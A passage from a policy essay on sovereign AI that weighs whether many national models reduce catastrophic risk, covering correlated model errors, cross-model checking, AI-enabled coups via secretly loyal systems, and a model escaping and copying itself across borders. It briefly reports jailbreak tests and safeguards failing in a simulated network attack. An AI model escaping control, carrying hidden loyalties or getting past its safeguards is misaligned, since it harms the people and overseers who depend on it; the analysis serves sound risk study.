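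*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) scored how similar models' answers to open-ended requests were. DeepSeek's answers were about as close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to those of Alibaba's Qwen (0.82). Similar answers aren't necessarily wrong, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) argues that much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. It also found that the models' metaphors about time don't fall into the two groups that *Artificial Hivemind* reported. This criticism makes the high scores less striking, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek is about as close to an American competitor as to a Chinese one. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) found that Chinese models answer surveys about values more like Americans than like Chinese people.

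National models may be even less independent if they share a base model. Singapore's housing model and Abu Dhabi's K2 Think both build on Qwen, so a flaw in Qwen could affect both countries. In Kim and colleagues' data, when two closely related versions of Llama were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that even different company names are weak evidence of independence, because developers train on overlapping public data, copy from common bases and use the same tests.

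Models' safeguards may differ more than their answers do. In CAISI's 2025 test of a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered far more malicious requests than the American models did. But DeepSeek's safeguards may simply have been worse, in which case using its model alongside an American one would add a weak point without adding much protection.

A better test would take equally accurate models from different companies and compare pairs from the same country with pairs from different countries. It should include jailbreaks and agents' mistakes as well as exam questions.

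### Can one system replace or check another?

A second power-grid system helps during a blackout only if operators can switch to it in time, so they must have already connected it to the grid, tested it and trained staff to use it. Both systems also need separate sources of information. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) explains that different models can still fail together if they use the same corrupted data or faulty tools. Two national models might both leave the grid short of power if they use the same wrong weather forecast, or if they run in one data center that loses its electricity.

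A backup also has to be good enough. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that combining programs written by different models reduced shared failures more than varying the programming language or the instructions did. But the best combination was less reliable than the best single model. A country that replaces a strong foreign model with a weaker national one could therefore have more failures, though different ones from its neighbors'. Keeping the foreign model in use and the national one in reserve would avoid this.

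One model can also check another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models that had to accept or reject simple claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The danger is that both models accept a false claim, because then nobody notices. If each does so with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both do is

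p² + ρp(1 − p)

If p is 10 percent, both models accept a false claim 1 percent of the time when their errors are independent and 10 percent when they are identical. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. By the formula, that would reduce the rate of joint mistakes from 4.2 percent to 3.3 percent.

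The measured benefit of mixing model families was similarly small. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.9 percent for two models from different families. With another way of reading the models' judgments, mixing families made the result slightly worse. For now, a government that wants an AI system to check a foreign model might do better to pick the most accurate one available, whatever country it comes from.

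### One AGI project or several?

Fragmentation could also keep power from concentrating. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. A leader could make an AI workforce loyal to one person, build in secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or keep the most powerful systems for a small group. They recommend that developers share frontier systems with several parties, and that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers.

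Some people would prefer that Western countries merge their efforts to build AGI. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives the arguments for and against merging.

The first argument for a single project is that it would have no Western competitor to race against, and so less reason to skimp on safety. Pooling Western chips might also give it a bigger lead over China, so it could pause when AI became most dangerous. Governments would probably guard a single project better than several companies could guard themselves, making it harder for criminals or foreign spies to steal the model weights.

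Competing AI projects can restrain one another. Staff at a rival developer have the expertise to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes developers to sell their best systems instead of keeping them, which leaves everyone else better able to resist a developer that abuses its power. A single project would probably work more closely with the US government, so there would be fewer independent centers of power. The government could write rules to limit the project, but those in charge might ignore or repeal them once they had enough power, whereas competitors would be harder to remove.

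Forethought's best guess is that merging Western AI projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. It expects China to respond to a merged project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the weights. It also thinks governments could probably regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. Such regulation looked easier in 2024 than it does now, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened their safety promises. But the argument about China is strong, because a bigger Western lead is one of the main benefits of merging and a Chinese response could cancel it.

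Governments could also build AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* discusses the pros and cons of this and drafts a treaty. Shared control might prevent any one country from dominating the project, but the project itself could still become extremely powerful.

Competitors can restrain a leader only if they stay fairly close to it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a future in which AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes, in effect, a world government. Starting with five projects wouldn't prevent this if one could get far ahead of the others within months.

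This makes the argument weaker for sovereign AI than for competition in general. The United States already has several leading developers, and most national models elsewhere are too far behind to restrain any of them. A country that controls something frontier developers need, as the Netherlands does with advanced chipmaking machines, may have more influence than one with its own model.

Sovereign AI can concentrate power within a country. If a government supports one national developer and shuts out foreign ones, no local competitor can expose misuse, and citizens have fewer ways to get AI that their government doesn't control. The risk of a coup is therefore a good reason for a country to use several suppliers, including foreign ones.

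### Would duplication slow the frontier?

If merging projects would speed up AI by combining their chips, keeping them apart should slow it down and leave more time for safety research. National projects probably contribute little to this effect. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, and that all countries except the United States and China together had about 10 percent. American developers would have about 13 percent more computing power if they received every chip in those other countries. A developer whose computing power doubles every year would gain that much in about two months. Competition among American companies splits up far more chips.

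Split supply chains have caused longer delays, but mostly for countries and companies that were already behind. DeepSeek lost time when it tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, and US export controls held up Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Neither delay slowed OpenAI or Anthropic. In the long run, the controls may add to the world's supply of AI chips by giving Huawei a reason to make better ones.

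Duplication may also speed up progress, because Nvidia can spend some of its income from sovereign AI on designing faster chips. Forethought notes that a merged project might have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas than several competing ones, so pooling the chips might not be faster.

Even a real slowdown isn't always safer. If the leading developer slows down and its rivals don't, its lead shrinks and it has less time to pause later. Splitting up the work can also slow safety research, especially if countries stop sharing results. The argument that fragmentation lowers risk is strongest where countries waste money duplicating each other's work on more powerful models while their safety researchers keep working together. Nobody seems to have measured whether sovereign AI has this effect.

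### Can local AI help a country defend itself?

The Fable order showed why a country might want its own defenses. When the US government lifted its controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic at first restored access only for American organizations. A Canadian hospital couldn't use it to find weaknesses in its software, although attackers could still look for them with other models. A country with capable models, chips and security engineers could do this work without another government's permission. Local experts are also more likely to notice when a model's safeguards fail in their language.

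A country can do much of this without building a frontier model. It could download an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and run it in a national data center, where no foreign government could switch it off. Kimi K3 did worse than the best American models in the British and American institutes' hacking tests, but it could still find flaws that a hospital's staff had missed.

Attackers can download the model too, and its safeguards never stopped it during a simulated attack on a company network. Defenders can start with an advantage because they have access to their own systems and source code. But they have to install every fix, sometimes on thousands of old machines, while an attacker may need only one flaw. A country with too few security engineers would probably benefit more from training more of them than from having a national model.

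### When is one failure enough?

Fragmentation makes it more likely that something will fail somewhere and less likely that everything will fail together. Suppose each of the five countries' power-grid systems has a 10 percent chance of failing during an extreme heat wave:

| How the systems fail | All five fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.001% | 41% |
| Partly together | 5% | 28% |
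| Always together | 10% | 10% |

The middle row assumes a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw makes all five systems fail. Otherwise, each system can still fail independently, at a rate that keeps its total risk at 10 percent. The error correlation between any two of these systems is about 0.47, close to the 0.46 Chen measured between models from different families on one mix of tests.

If power-grid systems fail the way models fail on those tests, having five systems instead of one would only halve the risk of a blackout in all five countries at once. Even a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw would make such a blackout about a thousand times as likely as with fully independent systems. Test questions are a rough guide to power grids, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

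Whether fragmentation lowers the risk of a catastrophe therefore depends largely on how many systems have to fail to cause it:

| Hazard | Is one failure enough? | Likely effect of more separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Usually | More risk |
| Accidental loss of control | Yes, unless others can contain it | Probably more risk |
| Infrastructure failure | No, if a backup can take over | Less risk |
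| Seizure of power | No, if others can resist | Less risk while rivals stay close |
| War | Yes, if the war is large enough | Probably more risk |

Misuse is the clearest case against fragmentation. If one model helps someone make a dangerous virus, the virus can spread to countries whose own models would have refused. Other countries' AI might help them develop a vaccine, but only after people have started to fall ill.

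Loss of control is harder to classify. A model that escapes can copy itself across borders, so one escape could be enough to cause a catastrophe if the model is very capable. Fragmentation could help if the model is less capable, because separate AI systems might detect it and help people shut it down, but only if they were strong enough and didn't have the same fault.

A blackout in one country can kill people, but its neighbors can send electricity and repair crews. Variety among countries' AI systems helps most against the worst outcome, which requires many failures at once, provided the systems are really independent and the countries' grids are connected. Seizing power across borders also takes more than one failure, because someone has to gain control of a powerful AI system and everyone else has to fail to stop them.

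Rivals that could prevent a takeover could also fight each other. Five powers form ten pairs that could go to war, and a nuclear war between any pair could be a global catastrophe, although alliances and fear of retaliation make some of those wars very unlikely. A single dominant power would have no equal to fight, but a country's attempt to become dominant could start a war. Forethought gives the example of China blockading Taiwan to slow a merged Western AI project.
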